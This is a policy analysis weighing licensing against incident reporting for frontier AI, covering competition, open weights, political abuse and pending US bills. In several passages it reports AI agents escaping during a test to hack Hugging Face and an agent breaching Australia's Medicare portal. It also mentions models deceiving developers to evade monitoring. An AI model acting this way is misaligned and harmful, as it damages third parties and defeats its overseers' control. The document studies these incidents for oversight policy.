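OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still complained that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

OpenAI emailed Australia 83 days after the breach. For up to 54 of those days it did not know about the breach, and for at least 29 it knew but did not tell Australia. A duty to report within three days of discovery would have brought the notice forward to about August 15, but only better monitoring could have shortened the period before discovery. An American rule might also have sent the report to Washington rather than Australia, so it would have had to require notice to the victim too. The Australian government then took nine days to pass the message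 along internally, which no rule for OpenAI would have changed.

| Rule | Attack on Hugging Face | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports, as BIS proposed in 2024 | Probably no change, since they focused on plans and test results | Probably no change |
| Incident reports within three days of discovery | Perhaps a warning in May, if the rule covered unexplained traffic | Notice about 26 days earlier |
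| Mandatory testing before release | No protection, since the agents escaped during a test | No direct protection, since the agent was internal |
| License to release | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| License to train or use models internally | Might have prevented it, with good containment rules and inspections | Might have prevented it or led to earlier detection |

Mandatory testing could even add to this kind of risk. Testers have to let an agent try to hack to find out whether it can, so a law that requires more tests will lead to more hacking attempts. The law should therefore also set standards for the environment in which companies run the tests.

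Requiring a license to release a model might have helped indirectly. If OpenAI had expected officials to examine its security record before approving its next model, it would have had more reason to investigate the strange traffic in May. Carpenter and Ezell describe the same incentive among drugmakers. The size of the effect is a guess, because the engineers seem to have misunderstood the traffic, and a stronger incentive might not have corrected that.

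The argument for a training license also has a weak point, because officials would have had to know in advance which containment rules to impose, and OpenAI's own specialists had evidently believed their arrangements were adequate. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

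Investigation may therefore have to come before detailed rules. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the most serious ones. OpenAI did part of this voluntarily. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company published a 37-page account of the July attack in late August, and that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day. A reporting law could require such investigations without creating a license.

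### Would cheap training defeat a license?

In AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that licensing could not work for long. They reasoned that malicious developers would ignore a license requirement, so the government would have to detect unlicensed training, mainly by watching data centers. But training any given model becomes cheaper each year, so the government would have to watch ever smaller computers, until so many people could afford the training that nobody could police them all. In their view, licensing would gain the government "at most" a few years.

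Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to the same standard fell by a factor of 44. Training Falcon, then one of the best open language models, took 384 chips running for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At $1.44 per chip-hour, the lowest cloud price cited, that comes to roughly $800,000.

Later evidence supports their prediction that costs would fall. A training run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $70 million. At the pace of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, an ability that first required such a run would cost about $320,000 three years later. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, it would cost $2.6 million, which many companies, universities and criminal groups could pay.

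Being the first to develop a new ability is still very expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. That sum covers much more than training, including years of future service to customers, but few organizations can commit that much, so a regulator can easily identify the companies at the frontier. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a license cannot keep a particular ability out of everyone's hands forever, but their argument is weaker against a license that makes leading companies check each new ability when it first appears.

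Open-weight models shorten the delay that such a license can impose. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and 16 months later Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which it had trained with nearly twice as much compute. An American licensing requirement could have stopped Meta from publishing them, but it could not have stopped a developer in another country from publishing a similar model.

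Whether a 16-month delay is worthwhile depends on how people use it. Software companies can fix many flaws in that time, which is why Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos. With biological weapons, Amodei notes, attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. A delay there helps only if governments use it to prepare, for example by stockpiling protective equipment or improving the detection of new diseases.

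Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about intrusive enforcement also deserves weight. ControlAI would require a license for any data center that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second, a thousandth of the 2023 order's reporting threshold for clusters. Fifty of Northlight's chips would reach that speed, but they would need more than three years at full speed to train a model at ControlAI's own threshold of 10^25 operations. The government would have to license and inspect many data centers that pose little danger, and it would still miss someone who spread the work over several smaller ones.

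### Liability, audits and emergency powers

Licensing competes with several other ways to control a dangerous model, each of which acts at a different time.

| Tool | When it acts | Where it works best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | After the harm | Limited harms with known victims | Damage larger than the company's assets |
| Outside audits | At any time | Weak security and poor internal procedures | Dangers the company knows about but will not fix |
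| Emergency halt | Once officials know of a danger | Models that run on the company's own computers | Published or stolen weights |
| License to release | Before release | Publication of weights, and abilities that tests can find | Internal use, and abilities that tests miss |
| License to train | Before training | Theft and accidents during development | Abilities that nobody predicted |

Liability suits a case like the Medicare breach fairly well because the victim is known, the damage was limited and OpenAI can afford to pay. But someone would have to discover the breach before anyone could sue, so liability depends on incident reports more than its supporters tend to admit.

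Auditors can inspect a company's conduct during development, which a license to release does not cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside assessment of safety and security practices at the leading companies. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, however, that evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. They see a possible middle step in contracts that give an outsider the right to halt a system, which companies could sign before any law requires them to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's policy proposal would not let the evaluator block a release, while Anthropic's would let the government block one.

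Emergency powers let safe models reach the market without waiting for approval. Anthropic's response to the Commerce Department's letter in June 2026 showed how quickly a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. But the letter also showed the drawbacks of improvising. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* treats the episode as a recall for which officials had no prepared procedure. A month later, the Cato Institute (2026) complained that nobody knew what had made the withheld models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough.

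Congress could fix much of this by deciding in advance what justifies a halt and what ends it. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such a rule to stock exchanges' practice of suspending trading when prices move past a fixed level. For a model that runs on its developer's computers, a well-designed halt combined with prompt incident reports could provide much of the protection of a license at a lower cost, if the harm builds slowly enough for officials to notice it. This combination cannot replace advance permission when a developer plans to publish the model's weights, or when a single misuse could kill thousands of people before anyone reports it.

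## What would licensing do to competition, open models and political freedom?

Licensing can keep harmless competitors off the market as well as dangerous models. Critics object that it would protect the largest AI companies, make it very hard to publish model weights, let officials punish companies for political reasons, and slow American developers while Chinese ones catch up. The strength of each objection depends on how Congress designs the license, and some of them also apply to reporting rules.

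### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Much of the cost of a license is fixed. A company has to hire lawyers, run tests and document its security whether it has a hundred customers or a hundred million. If an application cost $20 million, that would be 0.4% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $5 billion and half of annual revenue for one that earns $40 million. Waiting for approval also hurts the smaller company more, because it may have nothing else to sell. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) makes the point about fixed costs. Lyons (2026) adds in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that companies would have to make their products more alike to meet the requirements, which leaves them fewer ways to compete.

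Evidence from other industries supports the same conclusion but is hard to apply to AI. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion. Another study found that novel medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies. But the drug figure includes research that companies would need to do under any rules, so it does not measure how much the approval system adds to the cost.

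Computing power is already the main barrier to entry at the frontier of AI. A training run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $70 million, and the leading companies commit far more to data centers. A $20 million license application would matter little to them and most to a challenger that had raised just enough money to train one large model.

Critics also suspect that large companies want this barrier. Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that companies calling for regulation often play a decisive role in writing it. Lyons does not doubt that Altman was sincere about safety in 2023, but cites the economist Harold Demsetz's remark that utilities have often sought regulation because of "the inconvenience of competition."

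The companies' record is more mixed than this theory predicts. By May 2025, Altman had told senators that requiring government approval before models are released would be "disastrous," according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). In Europe, Google and Microsoft lobbied for rules on businesses that build products from general-purpose models rather than on the models' developers. They would have had little reason to do this if they expected rules on developers to shield them from rivals. Large companies seem to lobby for whatever rules suit them at the time, which only sometimes include licensing.

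Capture can also happen after a licensing system exists. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, oversaw more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he recalls that broadcast licenses were once supposed to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. The industry gradually persuaded the government to weaken or drop those expectations, while license holders kept their protected position and used their profits to gain political influence.

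Groups other than large AI developers would also try to influence an agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of powerful groups in education, health care, law and the media. They could press a central regulator to hold back models that compete with them.

Wheeler concludes that the duties attached to a license matter more than the permission it grants. He proposes a new federal agency that would set standards for the effects of AI and apply them to every developer. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that emitted a weak radio signal. The toy had to meet the FCC's limits on interference, but the FCC did not tell the manufacturer how to design it. A similar rule for AI could bar all developers from offering a model that gives working instructions for making a pathogen, without reserving the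 market for a few license holders.

This distinction is useful, but the comparison with broadcasting has limits. Broadcast licensing has to exclude someone because only so many stations can share the airwaves, whereas an AI agency could license every developer that qualified. Standards that an agency enforces only after release would also come too late to prevent the most severe harms.

### Can Congress exempt small developers?

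The most direct reply to the competition objection is to license only large developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already limit their main duties to "large" frontier developers. Both laws define these as developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York also exempts accredited universities when they do academic research. If a licensing law used the same limits, the company with $40 million in revenue would pay nothing.

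But an exemption based on size can miss a dangerous model. In 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed licensing only "dominant" platforms, which they defined by users and sales. Guha and colleagues objected that OpenAI had been relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT. A company like that could release a model with dangerous new abilities before it had enough customers to need a license.

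Congress therefore has to choose between protecting small competitors and covering every dangerous model, unless it lowers the cost of compliance. For example, it could pay for small developers' tests and still require their models to pass. Guha and colleagues also suggest starting with regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under an agency's supervision. Sandboxes would let officials learn what a reasonable test costs before they require it of everyone.

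Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that anyone could enforce a license for long, but they also argued in "AI as Normal Technology" that licensing would concentrate the industry. A license that cannot be enforced could still do this if law-abiding American startups obeyed it while criminals and foreign developers ignored it. It would then reduce competition without doing much for safety.

### Why is a license hard to meet after publishing the weights?

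The developer of a closed model runs it on computers it controls or rents, so after release it can still block a user, repair a safeguard or switch the model off. Suppose a license required Northlight, the imaginary developer, to do all of this, and Northlight published its model's weights. If officials then discovered that the model helps people produce a pathogen, Northlight could post a safer version, but it could not delete the 50,000 copies that people had already downloaded. It would breach its license the first time officials ordered a recall, so its lawyers would probably advise it never to publish weights.

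In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani called licensing and liability "inimical to openness." They noted that a developer cannot prevent particular uses of a published model or guarantee that all its output carries a watermark. On balance, they welcomed the 2023 executive order because it imposed neither licensing nor liability.

They did not consider the order's reporting rule a serious obstacle to open models, all of which had then been trained with well under 10^26 operations. But they saw a gap in the rule, because anyone could cheaply fine-tune a published model until it behaved very differently, and nobody would have to report the new version. They also recognized that the reports might be a "stepping stone" to licensing.

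Having fewer open models would have drawbacks for safety as well as competition. Guha and colleagues observe that much of what the public knows about large models comes from research on open ones, and that licensing could make it harder for users to expose flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2023 about a "monoculture," in which thousands of applications depend on one company's model. A single security flaw could then affect all of them. If many employers screened job applicants with the same model, a person rejected by one employer might be rejected by all of them.

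Supporters of licensing answer that a model should be reviewed before its weights are published because they cannot be recalled afterward. If Northlight keeps its model closed for six months, it can still publish the weights later, and customers can use the closed version in the meantime.

This reply is a better argument for a single review before publication than for a license with continuing duties. Reviewers would have to test the model with its safeguards removed, because any user who downloads it can remove them. They should also compare it with models that people can already download. The Biden administration's 2025 export rule applied similar reasoning when it exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open one. If Northlight's weights passed this review, Northlight could publish them, and its only remaining duty would be to promptly report any danger it later discovered.

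Such a license would still restrict open development. A university or nonprofit may be able to publish a model but not run it for millions of users, so being refused permission to publish could end its project. The law could reduce this harm by requiring officials to reconsider a refusal once comparable weights are available elsewhere. The objection is therefore very strong against a license that relies on the developer always being able to withdraw its model, but only moderate against a single review of the most dangerous abilities.

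### Could officials use a license to punish critics?

An official who can block a model's release controls the company's revenue from it, which is why the James Madison Institute warned that demands for safeguards could grow into demands about speech. Suppose each week of review costs Northlight $50 million in sales, and an official mentions that approval would come sooner if the model were more positive about the president's economic record. Northlight could refuse and sue, but changing the model would cost little and might leave no public record.

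In the Cato Institute's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) argues that the FDA has imposed extra reviews on drugs for political reasons and that an AI agency would probably punish companies the administration disliked. He considers the danger greater for AI because people use it to create speech. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) cites as a precedent the rule that former national security officials must submit their books for review before publication. Even this narrow process has produced years of disputes over delays and limits on legitimate speech.

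Yet Londoño thinks the informal controls of 2026, which he calls "a licensing system in disguise," were in some ways worse than a formal license. The FDA must base its decisions on specific risks, and Congress sets the limits of its power. Anthropic had no such protection in June. It claimed that officials had helped test its models and assured the company that they were safe, but the Commerce Department then restricted them on the basis of verbal evidence. Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the restriction lifted.

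OpenAI's experience raises a similar concern. Altman said the company made "many changes" during talks with the administration before releasing its new models in July (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). He described the talks as collaborative but did not say what had changed. The changes may all have concerned hacking, and neither Smillie nor Londoño reports that officials asked for different political answers. But the government published no standard and no record of its requests, so outsiders cannot check whether they did.

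Government agencies also treated Anthropic inconsistently. The Pentagon was removing the company's model from its computers while the National Security Agency was installing it on classified networks, as Liccardo (2026) points out in *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee*. Liccardo, a member of Congress, wants a statute to bring order to such decisions.

A restriction can affect speech even if officials don't care about the content of a model's answers. The Cato Institute argues that the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could affect access to information far more than official pressure against a particular kind of speech would. Such pressure might remove one topic from a model's answers, while the June letter led Anthropic to withdraw both models entirely.

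### Which safeguards would help?

Defenders of licensing can accept most of this criticism and ask Congress to limit officials' discretion. Even Londoño, who opposes a system like the FDA's, wants public reasons for decisions, a chance to appeal, limits set by statute and clear criteria that cover only significant risks. Other safeguards address delay and political appointments.

| Safeguard | Abuse it would make harder | Remaining weakness |
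|---|---|---|
| Published standards | Officials invent a reason for refusal after they see who applied | Vague terms such as "unacceptable risk" leave room for favoritism |
| Written public reasons | Officials hide a political motive | They can write a technical pretext or classify the evidence |
| A deadline for decisions | Officials punish a company by delaying its review | A short deadline may lead to careless approvals or automatic refusals |
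| Fast review by a judge | Officials refuse without legal grounds | Judges often defer to the government on national security |
| A ban on considering lawful opinions | Officials demand changes to political answers | Private pressure can continue outside the formal process |
| An independent, bipartisan agency | The president directs individual decisions | The president can probably fire its leaders |

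The deadline matters because a company can challenge a refusal but may not be able to challenge a delay. It works only if the law specifies what happens when officials miss it. If the model is then approved automatically, the agency can no longer punish a company by delaying, but a dangerous model may get through when reviewers are overworked. A compromise would let the agency ask a judge for one extension, explaining what evidence it still needs.

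An agency's independence from the president has become harder to guarantee. Congress used to protect the leaders of some agencies by letting the president fire them only for a cause such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The ruling probably extends to other commissions that use executive power, such as those that issue binding rules, decide cases or sue companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). An AI licensing agency would almost certainly do some of these things.

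On the same day, the Court upheld the protection against removal for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition," which a new AI agency would almost certainly lack. In 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an "independent oversight body" for AI, but the president could probably now fire the leaders of such a body at will.

Congress still has other ways to limit presidential control. It can make the agency's leaders subject to Senate confirmation, set procedures the agency must follow, and require a quorum or a supermajority vote before the agency acts. On a commission with three members from the president's party and two from the other, requiring four votes to refuse a license would mean that at least one opposition member had to agree.

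A supermajority rule protects companies from political refusals only if the law requires the extra votes to block a model, not to approve it. If developers need approval, a commission that cannot gather four votes for it keeps every model off the market, whereas the same deadlock allows every release if developers can release a model unless the commission blocks it.

Congress could also leave testing to private evaluators, but this would not fully separate testing from politics. Under GAAIA, a pending bill, CAISI would license the organizations that audit large developers. The Cato Institute calls this system "pseudo-independent." An evaluator that depends on CAISI for its license may hesitate to clear a model that officials dislike.

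Dropping the license would not remove the problem either. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) warns that proposals for emergency shutdown powers leave it unclear who would use them and when they would be justified. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) raises the same concern about the government's existing powers to sanction AI companies. The political objection applies strongly to any power that officials can use without published limits, whether or not Congress calls it a license.

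### Would delays help Chinese developers?

The Center for Data Innovation notes that the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, while AI development cycles often last only months. Even with a one-year review, a model could be out of date by the time it was approved.

But aircraft reviews are an extreme comparison. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA's median review time for drugs fell from 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992 to about 10 months for standard applications in 2018, although researchers think the agency may have saved time by accepting weaker evidence. The FDA had also approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, including 221 in 2023. These products are much narrower than a frontier model, but they show that an agency can review AI products in large numbers. The FDA is also experimenting with approvals that cover limited future updates, so companies don't have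 to reapply for each one.

In 2026, the Commerce Department's restriction on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days for approval of a broad launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) nevertheless warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. It quoted OpenAI's view that such government access should not "become the long-term default." By September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling the voluntary review of the company's next model, Astra, a "productive process," according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). This suggests that a short review is tolerable, though Altman had reason to avoid criticizing the process while his company's product was under review.

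Even a short delay could matter if it drives customers elsewhere. At the May 2025 Senate hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that the race with China would depend most on "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world," as Tech Policy Press reported. Chinese developers publish some of the most capable open-weight models. A bank in Brazil that cannot get an American model may download a Chinese one, build its systems around it and see little reason to switch later. US licensing rules would not bind the Chinese developer, and American companies could download the same weights. Licensing could then lead customers to use models that US officials had not reviewed instead of American models that had passed review.

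This is a particular concern for American open-weight developers, whose products compete most directly with Chinese models. Huddleston (2026), in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, argues that preventing competitive open models from developing in the United States would ultimately harm the American industry's global position. A narrow license would do less damage, because American developers could still freely publish models no more dangerous than those already available.

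Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) calls the need to beat China a "handy argument" that companies use to oppose regulation and hope to use to win bailouts and energy subsidies. That essay concerns state laws, but companies make the same case against federal licensing. Their motives justify checking the argument but not dismissing it. China already reviews models before launch, so developers in both countries would face a burden if the United States adopted licensing. However, China's review has not stopped its developers from publishing strong models.

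The main reply is that security failures do harm too. OpenAI rated Astra as its first model with "critical" hacking ability, a level at which the company says it needs stronger safeguards during development and before release. If foreign spies stole such a model, a Chinese rival could gain in an afternoon what took Northlight months of work.

Suppose Northlight is 180 days ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor and a review takes 30 days. The review would shorten its lead in the market by up to a sixth, but would not shorten its lead in research if its engineers kept working on the next model. Theft of the weights would eliminate the whole lead. If the lead were the only thing at stake, the review would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of theft by about 17 percentage points, which few reviews could do.

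Officials could also inspect the data center's security while the model was still in training, without delaying its release. The risk of theft is therefore a better argument for security rules than for a release license. The case for such a license has to rest on harms to the public, such as attacks on hospitals or power grids.

Delaying releases also has a mainly domestic drawback. In remarks published by Encode, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology observes that barriers to release would not reduce the risks of internal use and would prolong the period when companies have advanced models that the public and independent experts cannot examine.

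### Do the same objections apply to notification?

These objections also apply to notification requirements, but mostly with much less force. Guha and colleagues warn that a demanding registration system would also favor large organizations and could burden the researchers who help the public understand AI, but they expect licensing to have larger side effects. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a summary of their work, favors reports of harmful incidents and outside audits with government oversight, because these would inform the government without requiring a much larger staff.

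The reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would have had a small entry cost, according to several estimates. BIS's figures imply about 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) used three AI models to estimate the first year's work. ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours, Grok's 380 and Claude's 1,140. At about $100 an hour, the wage that a California study used for lawyers, that work would cost $28,000 to $114,000. Rinehart also cites an executive at a cryptocurrency payments company who put the annual cost at $570,000 to $815,500.

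None of these estimates is very reliable, since the AI models' figures were guesses and the executive worked in another industry. But even the highest is only about 1.2% of the cost of a $70 million training run, so a company that could pay for a run above the compute threshold could also afford to report it.

| Objection | Against a license | Against notification |
|---|---|---|
| It protects large companies | Moderate to strong, depending on costs and exemptions | Weak above a high threshold; stronger if small developers must report |
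| It prevents open-weight release | Very strong with continuing duties, moderate with a single review | Weak, since a developer can report and then publish |
| It gives officials political control | Strong without firm limits on discretion | Weak to moderate, since officials gain information but no veto |
| It helps Chinese competitors | Moderate for a short review, strong for a long one | Weak, since the company does not have to wait |

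Officials could still misuse reports by leaking a disfavored company's test results or burdening it with questions. The reports could also help China if spies obtained them. Secure submission and a limited list of questions would address much of these risks.

These ratings assume that a company can release its model without waiting for a reply. If Congress added a 90-day waiting period, competitors would gain as much time as they would under a license with a 90-day review, and officials would have time to press for changes.

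## Which laws and bills require reports, and which require approval?

As of early December 2026, no US law requires a company to get permission before releasing an AI model in the United States. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York will do the same starting January 1, 2027. Most of the leading proposals in Congress would add outside testing or let officials stop a dangerous model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released.

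### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers," defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and decide whether to release a model. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, commit cyberattacks or other serious crimes without meaningful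 human oversight, or escape their developers' control.

Developers also have several deadlines:

- **By the day of release:** publish a report on the new model. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' role.
- **Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule:** large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.
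- **Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident:** report it to the same office.
- **Within 24 hours, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury:** tell an authority such as the police.

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter, but the state amended it to follow California's definitions and thresholds closely. A developer must report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

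Under the 2023 executive order, companies told the federal government in confidence about planned training runs, red-team results and large computing clusters. Neither California nor New York requires notice of planned runs or clusters, but much of what large developers write under the state laws is public. Both states also require incident reports, which safety groups had asked BIS to add to its 2024 rule.

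Suppose SB 53 had applied to Northlight, the imaginary developer that released its model on November 10 after finding that the model helped beginners with a step in producing a pathogen. Northlight would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessment by that day, nine days before its test results were due to BIS. It could have left details out of the summary for reasons such as public safety.

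SB 53 also requires companies to follow their own frameworks. If Northlight's framework ruled out releasing a model that helps beginners make a pathogen, the release would have broken the law. California still could not have required Northlight to get approval first, and the fine would have been small. With sales of $50 million a week, Northlight would take in enough to cover a $1 million fine in less than four hours. It could also avoid breaking the law by writing a vaguer framework.

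The laws also leave out some serious incidents. A critical safety incident must generally involve actual harm, such as death or injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026, there was no evidence that anyone was hurt, so California's 15-day deadline probably would not have applied. If it had, OpenAI would have had to report the incident to California by about August 27, two weeks before it emailed Australia.

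### Federal proposals for reports, audits and tests

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that lawmakers had introduced dozens of AI bills. One of the least demanding on frontier models is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop later models on their own. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, its sponsors present it as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. The employees had asked the government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Monitoring would give officials some of the information they need to pace development, but no way to slow it.

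In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act. Its 269 pages also cover the workforce, cybersecurity and research, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, as in California, and release safety reports before deploying new models. They would also have to report accidents to CAISI and undergo audits by private organizations licensed by CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

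This draft licenses auditors, so Northlight would not need a license to release a model. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists civil penalties and injunctions (court orders) for companies that fail to comply. Roll Call put the maximum penalty at $1 million a day. An injunction might delay a release if Northlight refused an audit, but that is different from a power to refuse a model because it is dangerous.

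The draft defined some dangers more broadly than the states do. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that deaths and damage would not have to come from a single incident. If a model helped 60 attackers kill one person each, the total could count as catastrophic under the draft but not under SB 53. A critical safety incident also would not require actual harm, so the Medicare breach would have had a better chance of qualifying. But the draft left out models that use deception to evade monitoring, which may be one of the earliest signs that a developer is losing control.

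The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create an Energy Department program to test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

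The bill would make testing mandatory, with a strong sanction, but it would not require a license, because a developer that cooperates does not need a particular test result. It would also have the Energy Department propose a permanent oversight system to Congress. The bill's sponsors, who had outlined a licensing body in 2023, thus treated testing as a way to learn what further regulation to adopt.

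Some AI companies were also calling for rules by then, though milder ones. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for managing risks before release.

In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* went further and proposed a mandatory evaluation by CAISI before release, arguing that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can replicate. But CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore concluded that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also warned that definitions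 can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

### Powers to stop a dangerous model

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R), would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

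A company could owe up to $2 million a day for lacking a working kill switch and up to $20 million for ignoring a shutdown order. Northlight's sales average about $7 million a day, so the larger penalty would give it a strong reason to obey, but the smaller one might not. Safety groups praised the bill, and its narrow purpose makes it less likely to be abused than a general power over releases. But the bill cannot help once a developer has published a model's weights.

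Obernolte and Trahan added an emergency power to their own plan in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, called it "still a visibility bill at heart" but with a "big stick" attached. The bill kept the reports and audits from the June draft and dropped the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* states its purpose as federal oversight of "development and deployment." Like the state laws, the original bill used a threshold of 10^26 operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) specifies that the count includes the original training run and any later substantial modification. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fell below that number, but officials could adjust the thresholds by rule, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER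 Act Explained* (2026). Adjustable thresholds are better than ones that only a legislature can change.

The bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and the largest to also hire licensed auditors to assess how they manage, monitor and reduce risks. Incident reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, as Capitol Releases reported, and state attorneys general could ask to receive them too.

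In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the AI auditing organization AVERI called the FRONTIER Act the "strongest" safety proposal to date but asked for changes. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that employees would have no channel for reporting violations. The omission is serious because auditors may never see a problem that the company hides from them.

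### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would allow a model's release or use to be blocked only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

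Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each company and its models. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The government would then have to prove the risk in court before it could block the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

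Officials who learned that Northlight's model helps beginners with a step in producing a pathogen could show that the danger was foreseeable. But to show that it was "imminent," they might need evidence that someone was ready to use the model for an attack, and they would rarely have such evidence before release.

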